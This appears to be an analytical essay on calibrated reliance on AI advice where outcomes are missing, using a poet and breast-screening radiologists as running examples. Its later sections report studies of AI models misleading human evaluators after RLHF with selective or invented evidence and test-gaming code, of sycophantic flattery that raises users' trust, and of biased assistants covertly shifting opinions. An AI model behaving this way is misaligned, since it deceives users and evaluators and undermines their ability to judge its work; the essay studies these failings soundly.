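An AI can also influence what its user thinks about the subject they are writing on. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side, while others wrote without help. Independent judges found that people with an assistant argued for its side more often. When surveyed afterwards, these participants also held opinions closer to that side, and most had not noticed that the assistant was biased.

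In experiments with more than 2,500 people, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found similar shifts on several political issues, including standardised testing and the death penalty. Warning participants about the bias did not prevent the shifts.

These changes are not good evidence of trust. People who deliberately follow an adviser have some opinion of how good it is, but many of these participants didn't realise they were following one. They may have persuaded themselves by writing down arguments that the software made easy to write. The experiments also concern political and social opinions, so they do not show that a suggested line can change what a poet finds beautiful, though taste is unlikely to be completely immune to suggestion.

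### Trusting the AI's taste or inspecting its drafts

People can use an AI constantly without thinking much of its judgement, because a draft costs little to read and nothing to throw away. Suppose the woman is stuck on the last line of her poem. Reading ten suggestions takes her two minutes, and a usable one would save her 20. If p is the chance that she finds one, asking saves time on average when

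p × 20 > 2

or whenever p is more than 10%. She could reasonably ask every day while expecting to reject all ten suggestions nine times out of ten. A doctor cannot treat diagnoses this way, because she can't tell by reading ten of them which one is correct.

A poet who cuts a stanza she liked because a chatbot called it weak is putting its judgement ahead of her own. Usage data rarely separate this kind of reliance from routine editing help. Chatterji and colleagues put editing and critique in a single category, so a request to fix a poem's commas counts the same as a request for an opinion on the poem.

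Inspecting the chatbot's lines protects her only as far as her judgement stays independent. The experiments with biased assistants suggest that reading and using suggestions can change how people judge them. If the chatbot's lines gradually shape her idea of a good ending, she will reject fewer of them, and a record of her choices will look as if the chatbot had learned her taste.

### Commas, facts and voice

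Writers can check only some parts of most pieces of writing. They can look up a spelling, a grammar rule or the date of a battle, and count the syllables in a line. A chatbot's errors of this kind are often easy to correct, but only if writers check. An invented date in a smooth paragraph looks the same as a real one, so writers can rely too much on an AI even for the parts that have right answers.

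Voice is partly a matter of opinion, but a reader can judge whether a passage sounds like Margaret Atwood by comparing it with her books. In the experiment, MFA-trained readers agreed moderately on resemblance to the author (kappa was 0.58 with prompted AI and 0.54 with the fine-tuned model). The woman has no such books to compare with if she is still working out what her own voice should be. A chatbot can imitate her earlier poems closely and still give her bad advice, because she may be trying to write differently.

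Artistic merit is the hardest quality to check, and a conversation with a chatbot may move from commas to merit without any sign that the standard has changed. A chatbot that corrects 20 commas and then recommends a new ending has shown only that it knows punctuation. None of these experiments tested whether correcting the commas makes writers more likely to accept the new ending.

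## Whether caution in contested fields is a mistake

A writer who accepts a chatbot's comma corrections but ignores the new ending it suggests may be missing good advice, or she may be right. To call her caution a mistake, we would have to say what she should have done instead, which is hard even when a task has a right answer.

### Comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual test of appropriate reliance, whether a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice, does not distinguish between two failings. A person may follow an AI too often or too rarely overall, or follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. The researchers separate these failings by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always makes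 the choice with the highest expected payoff.

The person first answers alone, then sees the AI's answer and chooses between the two. Her reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI. The framework then compares four average scores:

- R₀: the score from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is higher
- R: the ideal decision-maker's score
- Rₘ: the best score an ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did
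- B: the person's own score

loss from following the AI too much or too little = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

loss from following it in the wrong cases = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

The denominator is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case instead of always siding with the better of the two.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had led participants to over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Choosing the wrong suggestions to accept hurt it much more, so advising them to be more cautious in general would hardly have helped. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker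 gained little from their opinions.

All four scores require a correct answer for every case and a rule for how much each answer is worth, but the reliance level and the weight of advice can be calculated without either.

### Two panels, one poet

Suppose the woman and her chatbot choose different versions of 100 lines, and she then adopts the chatbot's version of 80. A panel of experts thinks she was wrong to do so in 10 cases, which makes her over-reliance rate 10/80, or 12.5%. A second, equally qualified panel thinks she was wrong in 25, so the same behaviour gives a rate of 31%.

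The panels can even disagree about the direction of her mistake. Suppose both think the chatbot also had the better version of 15 of the 20 lines where she kept her own, and that an ideal decision-maker could foresee each panel's verdicts:

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopted lines that the panel calls wrong** | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 25 of 80 (31%) |
| **Lines on which the chatbot's version was better** | 70 + 15 = 85 | 55 + 15 = 70 |
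| **Ideal reliance level** | 85% | 70% |
| **Her reliance level** | 80% | 80% |
| **Right choices she made** | 70 + 5 = 75 | 55 + 5 = 60 |

By the first panel's standard she was slightly too cautious, and by the second's she followed the chatbot too often. But she was bad at picking which lines to keep, and by either standard she would have made ten more right choices if she had taken every suggestion. Researchers can draw a conclusion like this without deciding between the panels, as long as it holds under every standard that informed people defend.

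A missing result is a different problem because a better study can't fix it. If a biopsy could settle each case, a doctor would have one true rate of over-reliance, and a better study would estimate it more accurately. Asking more experts of both kinds about the poem would only make each group's figure more precise, and there would still be two figures.

The idea of calibrated reliance can still apply here if the user says what she wants. If she is writing for a particular magazine, its editor's verdict can serve as the correct answer, and she relies on the chatbot well if she follows its advice on the lines where it predicts that verdict better than she does. Someone who thinks she should be writing for herself might still judge her reliance to be poor.

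Guo and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which neither the person nor the AI has any information about the right answer. The expected payoff is then the same however much the person relies on the AI. If neither the woman nor the chatbot can tell what the editor likes, she does no better on average by being cautious than by trusting it.

### Recognising an expert on a cognitive island

A poet without a panel or an editor has to decide for herself whether the chatbot is a good judge. Philosophers have discussed the same problem with human advisers. Nguyen (2018), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a "cognitive island" when it takes expertise to recognise expertise in it. In such a field, outsiders can't test for themselves who is good, and the field isn't connected to another where they can.

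Anyone can see whether a mechanic has fixed a car. Few people can assess a particle physicist's work directly, but nuclear engineers depend on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors run. Nguyen thinks morality and art are likely "islands", fields where outsiders can't check expertise in either of these ways, though he does not try to prove it. In jazz, for example, it is hard to think of anything outside the field that would fail if the critics were wrong.

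On this account, the chatbot's wins at chess give the woman no evidence about its taste in poems, because it could have terrible taste and still win. A working reactor, by contrast, is evidence for particle physics because the reactor would probably fail if the physics were badly wrong.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that nobody can make use of moral experts, because novices cannot identify them and experts do not need them. If he were right, the same would apply to any other island. Nguyen replies that most people who want advice are neither complete novices nor perfect experts. If a friend keeps pointing out details in paintings that a visitor had missed, and he sees each time that they matter, he has good reason to think she is more perceptive than he is, even though he is relying on his own eye to judge hers. The woman can test her chatbot in the same way. If it often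 points out weaknesses that she can then see for herself, she has some evidence that its judgement is good, even though no result will ever confirm it.

She can test the adviser only against her own taste. If her taste is poor, an adviser with the same faults will impress her, and its agreement will make her more confident in her taste. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and he stresses that people can fall into one without being lazy or dishonest. Because people judge experts by their own taste, those with different tastes will choose different experts, so nobody can resolve the disagreement between the two panels by finding a third that everyone accepts.

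### What a novice can go on

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) is somewhat more hopeful. He asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each gives, agreement from other experts, assessments by people qualified to judge the experts (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records.

Track records may be the best of these ways to judge an expert, because claims that only an expert can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Most people cannot tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that she has knowledge he lacks. A patient can sometimes judge a doctor this way too, after a long wait, but claims in a contested field never become this easy to check.

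Agreement from other experts is less useful than it seems. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if

P(second agrees | first makes the claim, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first makes the claim, and it is false)

If a second chatbot repeats the first one's praise 80% of the time, whether or not the poem is good, its praise adds no evidence that the poem is good, however many poems it has read. Chatbots from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so a user has reason to doubt that their opinions are independent. She also can't check whether the second chatbot repeats praise more often for good poems than for bad ones without a standard for when praise is true.

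Bias is easier to look for. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A company that wants users to come back has a reason to build a chatbot that praises their poems, just as a friend who wants to stay friends has a reason to praise them.

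Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that novices cannot apply these criteria well enough to settle the disputes where they most need help. Judging whether experts agree for good reasons takes detailed knowledge of their field. Fluent argument is a poor guide, because a skilled debater can seem more convincing than a real expert. Even a track record can be hard to interpret. If new brake pads work, the mechanic evidently knows how to fit them, but the customer still doesn't know whether the old ones needed replacing. In long-running disputes, people often disagree about what counts as success. Levy accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's, but thinks they do so mostly to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones.

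Goldman's criticism of fluency applies especially to chatbots. He allows that quick, smooth replies to an opponent may be a sign of expertise, though a very uncertain one. A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly on almost any subject, so its fluency hardly helps a user tell which subjects it is reliable on.

### What developers can train an AI to do well

The woman also has an argument for caution from what she knows about how chatbots are made. Developers train AI most effectively on tasks where a computer can check the answers, which it cannot do in contested fields. A chatbot may therefore be far better at games and mathematics than at judging poems, so its record in games and mathematics is weak evidence of how well it judges poems.

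The case for the first premise rests on how reinforcement learning works. A model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to produce more like the successful ones. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a checker can assess one within seconds, it can assess many at once, its scores closely follow real quality, and it can rank solutions from better to worse. A sudoku solution is quick to check even when it was slow to find, whereas a new diet can be invented in a moment but takes years to test. Wei expects AI to develop a "jagged edge", with much greater ability on tasks that are easy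 to verify.

The mechanism is convincing, but Wei's main evidence for the law is weaker. He points out that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to verify. But researchers choose benchmarks partly because they can score them, so the same pattern would appear even if AI were improving just as fast at tasks nobody can score. The pattern therefore doesn't show how much worse AI does on tasks that can't be checked.

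The second premise fits art much better than medicine. Wei explains that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work beforehand, as when a teacher prepares an answer key. An answer key for poems would have to start from somebody's preferences, but a hospital with ten years of mammograms and later diagnoses already has something close to an answer key. Developers can therefore train an AI within days on outcomes that took years to arrive. The key has gaps and errors, because some women never return and pathologists disagree. Even so, a doctor's two-year wait for a result doesn't mean that the AI's developers had to wait as well.

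### Training beyond checkable answers

Developers can also improve an AI's work in contested fields without automatic checks. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, training ChatGPT on an author's complete works was enough to make expert readers prefer its prose, even though no automatic checker rated its sentences. This result is evidence of skill at imitation rather than criticism.

In 2025 and 2026, developers also used written rubrics more in training. People or an AI list what a good answer should do, another model scores each attempt against the list, and the scores guide the training. This lets developers use reinforcement learning for medical advice, essays and other work with no single right answer. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) similarly expects authors to share documents with checklists showing that several language models have confirmed, for example, that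 the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent, the main idea is new and the writing is readable. Mathematicians and programmers already use automatic checks this way, and he thinks other knowledge workers will follow as language models get better at judging correctness.

This is only a prediction, and the items on his list vary widely in how objective they are. An AI can check a date against a reliable source, but whether a text is "readable" depends on the reader. Rubrics make scoring fast and cheap, but they also depend on the judgement of whoever writes them. If the first of the two panels writes the rubric, training may make the chatbot better by that panel's standard and worse by the other's. A medical rubric involves judgement too, but researchers can eventually test it by seeing whether patients do better when the advice scores well.

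Another objection is that skills may generalise. A model that learns to catch its own mistakes in a proof may also get better at noticing contradictions in a medical report. *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), a blog post about human experts, half-jokingly proposes taking investment advice from economists who were right about when people first settled the Americas while that view was still unpopular. People who are good at telling true claims from false ones in one field might be good at it in many others.

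Levy gives a reason to doubt this. Experts are usually much less reliable than specialists when they judge fields outside their own, although their skills sometimes transfer. Both arguments are about people, so we can draw only tentative conclusions about AI from them. Training on checkable tasks probably improves the parts of criticism that resemble those tasks, such as noticing that a poem changes tense by accident, but it is much less clear that it improves a chatbot's judgement of the poem's quality.

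### Weak evidence of skill

A worked example shows how much the training argument supports. Suppose half of all chatbots judge poems well by the standard the woman cares about. If developers can raise mathematical skill separately, perhaps 95% of the good judges excel at mathematics and so do 85% of the bad ones. When she learns that her own chatbot excels at mathematics, the chance that it is a good judge becomes

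0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53

If developers could improve a chatbot's mathematics only by making it better at everything, perhaps just 30% of the bad judges would excel at mathematics, and the chance would rise to 0.76. These figures are invented, but they show why targeted training makes a good record in one task less informative about others.

Even in the first case, however, the record has not lowered her estimate. The argument gives her a reason not to let victories at chess or mathematics raise her trust very much. It doesn't show that the chatbot's opinion of her poem is bad. To reject that opinion, she would need some other reason, such as the chatbot praising every poem she shows it.

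### Whom else she could ask

People who defend greater reliance on AI can point out that human experts in these fields also lack good feedback. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a critic's 30-year career doesn't guarantee skill, because she has had plenty of practice but few clear corrections. Goldman cites a 1994 book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that cast serious doubt on the expertise of mental health professionals, despite their credentials. If the woman distrusts her chatbot because nobody can check its opinion, she should distrust the critic for the same reason. The chatbot should be compared with whoever she would otherwise ask, and often she would ask nobody.

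This is a good answer to someone who trusts critics merely because they are experts, but human readers still have one advantage over a chatbot, which can only predict how a poem will affect people. A critic who says that a line moved her is reporting its effect on one of the people the poem might be for. A poet who wants to please thousands of strangers might find an accurate prediction more useful than one critic's reaction, but the prediction is a poor substitute if the poet wants to move that particular critic or people like her.

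In medicine, AI and human experts can be compared against patient outcomes. A hospital can have an AI and a second radiologist read the same mammograms, then eventually score both against the same biopsies and cancers diagnosed between screenings. Doctors may have good reason to be cautious about the AI at first. But if it misses fewer tumours than the second radiologist without raising more false alarms, a hospital that keeps preferring the radiologist's opinion will be making a mistake.

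## What can help when results are missing

Biopsies can eventually show a hospital which reading of a scan was right, but its radiologists have to use the AI in the meantime, and someone who asks an AI about a poem will never get such a result. Researchers have tried several substitutes for outcome feedback. A good substitute makes people follow an AI more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Suppose users accept 80% of an AI's correct answers and 60% of its incorrect ones. A warning that lowers these figures to 60% and 40% makes users more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad. If the warning changes them to 85% and 40%, it has improved users' judgement. Many studies report only how often people took the advice, which doesn't show whether they got better at judging it.

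### Stated confidence

An AI can attach a confidence level to each answer. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on the half of questions where it reports high confidence, and 65% on the other half. A user who is right 75% of the time on both halves would score 80% by always following it. If she follows it only when its confidence is high, she scores

(95% + 75%) / 2 = 85%

She can do this without results of her own, but only if someone has already compared the AI's confidence levels with known answers. If the AI reports high confidence on every question, she is back to 80% and can't tell that from the screen.

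In a 2024 study by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

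*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared confidence levels with five other aids. Its 108 participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes, first alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with an aid as well. The AI's answers alone raised participants' accuracy only from about 65% to 68%, although the AI was right 78% of the time. When the AI was wrong, participants gave up 46% of their own correct answers. When it was right and they had started with a wrong answer, they still ended up wrong 58% of the time. The researchers emphasise over-reliance, but failing to adopt the AI's correct answers was more common.

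Accuracy improved significantly among participants who saw confidence levels, but their trust in the AI did not. Only 18 people used each aid, however, and by then they were answering the same question for the third time, so the confidence levels may not fully explain the improvement. The trial in which doctors saw coloured traffic lights and accuracy ratings is somewhat better evidence, because it had a comparison group that saw neither.

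When a chatbot criticizes a poem, its confidence level has no clear meaning. "90% sure that the last line is weak" could mean that nine readers in ten would dislike the line, or that a particular editor would cut it. Somebody could test either prediction. But if the chatbot doesn't specify whose reaction it is predicting, the poet can't use the number to decide whether to accept the criticism.

### Declining to answer

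An AI can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Suppose it would get 80 of 100 questions right, but it declines to answer 20 on which it would have got only 8 right. It is then right on 72 of the 80 questions it answers, or 90%. A user who follows its advice on those 80 must get more than 8 of the other 20 right herself to do better than if the AI had answered all 100. Withholding advice therefore helps people who know something about the hard questions but can hurt people who don't.

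*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how people react to such an adviser. It analysed eight personal finance decisions by each of 455 people, who never learned whether they or the AI had been right. For each decision, participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and this group saw "No advice available" for two of the middle four decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

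The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest followed the AI's recommendation in 38% of decisions if it had always given advice and 53% if it had sometimes declined. Everyone else followed it in 73% and 68% of decisions, respectively, a drop that could be chance, but the difference in effect between the two groups was statistically significant. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how often their first answers were right.

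The silences seem to have kept confident users from losing patience with the adviser rather than won them over. When their first answer was wrong, those who always got advice switched 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those whose adviser was sometimes silent switched 61% of the time early on and 67% later. The second group also reported less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The adviser that never declined also sometimes recommended swapping one good option for another equally good one. Confident users might find this tiresome, but people who had faced more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later.

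The experiment does not show that withholding advice improves calibration. The AI's advice was always correct, and the researchers withheld it at random, so its absence told users nothing about the AI's accuracy. Confident users' final answers improved relative to other people's, but accepting more advice is almost certain to help when the advice is always correct. If the AI had been less accurate, the same increase in acceptance could have caused more mistakes.

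A chatbot that refused to judge poems would never mislead the woman about hers. But she would also miss out on suggestions that she could have judged for herself, which is a big loss if she finds even one in ten useful.

### Reasons a user can check

By 2023, researchers had run many experiments on whether AI explanations help people, with contradictory results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposed that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, so an account of how the AI reached the answer is not enough. The paper added that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

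A chess engine can show the moves by which its suggestion wins a rook, and the player can follow them on the board. A coloured patch on a mammogram shows the radiologist where the AI found something suspicious, but she still has to decide whether it is cancer. The patch could make her more confident in the AI without making her better at spotting its mistakes.

A later experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues fits this account. Eighty people checked factual claims using either a language model's explanations or passages from a search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those who read the explanations were faster, but they followed the model too readily when its explanation was wrong. Showing arguments for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, but did not make people significantly more accurate than the search results did. The meal-planning experiment is less useful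 here because improved accuracy is attributed to text explanations in its abstract but to visual ones in its results section.

When there is no correct answer to verify, a user can still check whether a reason is one she cares about. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested how much this matters to people. The researchers used a questionnaire about values to build three AI advisers for each of 121 participants. Suppose a participant valued caring for others above achievement and had to choose between attending a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. One adviser would recommend the party because being there shows care. Another would recommend it because it would help her reputation, which is the "right" advice for the wrong reason. The third would recommend staying at home for the sake of the friendship, which would last longer if she didn't overextend herself.

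Asked which adviser they would consult about each of eight dilemmas, participants chose the third in 40% of cases, the first in 31% and the second in 29%, so they did not simply look for agreement. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, and some participants may have chosen the third adviser because they actually agreed with its recommendation.

Participants no longer preferred the third adviser when they chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would recommend. They declined any adviser in 12% of choices for consultation, 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting on their behalf. People were evidently more reluctant to use an AI when they would have less chance to inspect its work.

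This study measured whom people would ask, not whether their decisions improved. A chatbot's reasons can still help a poet judge whether its advice suits her aims. If it recommends a more dramatic ending because readers like drama, but she is writing for people who don't, she can reject the advice without deciding whether the ending is good.

### Second opinions

Users can compare an AI's answers with another adviser's to see which are safer to rely on. If the two advisers' errors are unrelated, the answers they agree on are more likely to be right, and users can check the others more carefully.

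In three experiments published in 2024, Lu, Wang and Yin found that always showing a second opinion next to an AI's recommendation, whether from a person or another AI, reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. When participants could choose when to ask another person, over-reliance sometimes fell without an increase in under-reliance. Seeing a second opinion on every decision may mainly make people more cautious about following the AI, while those who ask only when in doubt can keep following its good advice.

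If one reader loves the ending of a poem and another finds it sentimental, the poet learns that people disagree about it, which she couldn't have learned from one reader. But the second reader doesn't help her estimate how often the first is wrong.

### Practice on cases with known answers

People can also practise with an AI on cases where somebody already knows the answer, then use it on cases where nobody does. This helps only if what they learn lasts after they stop seeing results.

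*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. The 577 participants first predicted whether an AI tool would succeed at each of ten diagrams, and saw the result after each prediction. The tool failed one, three or five times, always on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on more diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success, and saw no more results until the end.

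The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People therefore retained what they had learned from the failures, at least for the few minutes that the study lasted, but they seem to have applied it weakly. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, the chance to use it would be worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25 to someone who cared only about average winnings. Those values fall by 20 cents between the best and worst records, while the actual bids fell by 6 cents. The comparison is rough because success also depended on the participant's own instructions to the tool, so the right bids would be lower and closer together than these values.

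Failures on simple and complex diagrams lowered bids by similar amounts ($0.23 and $0.25), and the difference could be due to chance. Dreyfuss and Raux, by contrast, found that people lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed easy problems. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate strange errors if the pattern is easy to see, as it was with these diagrams. Calibrated reliance requires avoiding the tool on the diagrams it is likely to get wrong, and average bids don't show whether participants did that.

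Practice could be especially useful in breast screening. A radiologist may learn of only about eight missed cancers a year from her own work, but a hospital could collect 20 from old records and show them to her in an afternoon, alongside the AI's original readings. She would need to know that the AI misses tumours less often in normal use than in this collection, or she might distrust it too much. The hospital would also have to rerun the old cases whenever it updated the AI.

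The woman could practise too if she wants to please a particular magazine's editor. She could ask her chatbot to guess which of last year's submissions the editor accepted, provided it hadn't already seen the answers. This would teach her how well it predicts one editor's taste, but not how well it judges poems in general.

### When training rewards approval

All these aids become less useful if training makes an AI's mistakes harder to spot. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce answers that score well. The raters are in much the same position as users who get no results. They approve an answer if it looks right to them, so

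approval rate = P(right) × P(approved if right) + P(wrong) × P(approved if wrong)

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is 55%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of them, the approval rate rises to 65%, even though half of the answers are still wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in small models of the time. In one task, a model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 words or word fragments and argued for its answers. Paid evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other, programming students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers knew the right answers and compared each model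 before and after training.

The researchers used two reward systems for the reading questions, one based on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgements in this particular task. Training raised evaluators' approval by 9.4 percentage points with the general reward, 6.0 with the task-specific one, and 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely improved in any of the three. Evaluators also became less accurate. With the task-specific reward, the share of reading judgements they got wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

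The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. The researchers had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for the evaluators' judgement. This weakens the case for letting users check an AI's reasons, because training can improve the parts users are likely to check and leave mistakes elsewhere.

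The short time limits may have exaggerated the problem, and both models had only about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than leading chatbots have. Developers also now train heavily on answers that a computer can check. But Wen and colleagues could measure the gap between approval and correctness only because every question had a right answer. When people rate a chatbot's comments on poems, there are no right answers to check the ratings against.

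### Flattery, trust and return visits

An AI can also win approval by agreeing with users too much or flattering them, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on 11,587 prompts, mostly about personal problems and questionable behaviour. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the user in 51% of a set of online forum disputes in which the community had judged the user wrong.

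The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, those with the affirming AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. In the experiments that measured attitudes towards an AI's replies, people who got affirming replies reported 6% to 8% more trust in the AI's competence and were 13% more willing to consult it again.

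These results show that an AI can gain trust by agreeing with people, whether or not its advice is good, though they don't prove that participants were wrong about their own conflicts. The "dependence" in the title means that participants said they were willing to return after a single encounter, so the study doesn't show whether they came back more often or relied on the AI for more decisions. It also had no neutral AI for comparison, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The gap between the groups therefore reflects both people's liking for praise and their dislike of criticism.

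Telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a person lowered their trust in it, but the reply changed their opinion of the conflict just as much. Participants often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair", which suggests that many had not noticed the flattery.

These results seem to conflict with *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, in which people often chose an adviser who recommended against the option their values favoured. But the people in that study compared three advisers side by side on somebody else's dilemma. Most people who ask a chatbot about their own behaviour see one reply, and their opinion of themselves is at stake. A poet showing her own work is more like them than like the study's participants.

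### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules about how their models should behave. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published its current constitution in January 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. The version that OpenAI (2025) released in October lists expressing uncertainty, and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions, among the ways to limit harm from a model's mistakes. On the three matters that most affect users' trust, the two documents ask for the following:

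| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertainty** | Express as much confidence as the evidence supports, and admit to not knowing | Qualify answers that go beyond the model's knowledge or reasoning, especially where this would affect what the user does |
| **Flattery** | Avoid sycophancy and empty praise, and be honest even when it is unwelcome | Don't change position merely to agree, and give constructive criticism instead of praise alone |
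| **Dependence** | Don't encourage reliance that is against the person's real interests | Support the user's ties to other people, and don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance |

The rules on uncertainty and flattery are similar. Anthropic's rule on dependence is broader because it also covers practical reliance. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so someone who wants working code does not have to learn to write it. This standard does not require a correct verdict, so it can apply to a poem. But people can only endorse what they have noticed, and many participants who received flattery thought the AI was being objective.

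Under OpenAI's rule on flattery, the facts in a model's answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. When the question is subjective, the model should explain its assumptions and reasons, which gives the user something to check.

These are aims, and models don't always meet them. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" among the rules in the February 2025 version. Two months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested included GPT-4o and versions of Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released many newer models, so those scores may not describe what people use now.

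*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. Whether a model flatters is easier to test than whether it has good taste. An evaluator can give the model the same poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If it scores the poem 9 out of 10 the first time and 6 the second, and this keeps happening with other poems, the model is flattering its users. The woman could run the same test on her chatbot in a few minutes, though the test would not tell her which score her poem deserved.
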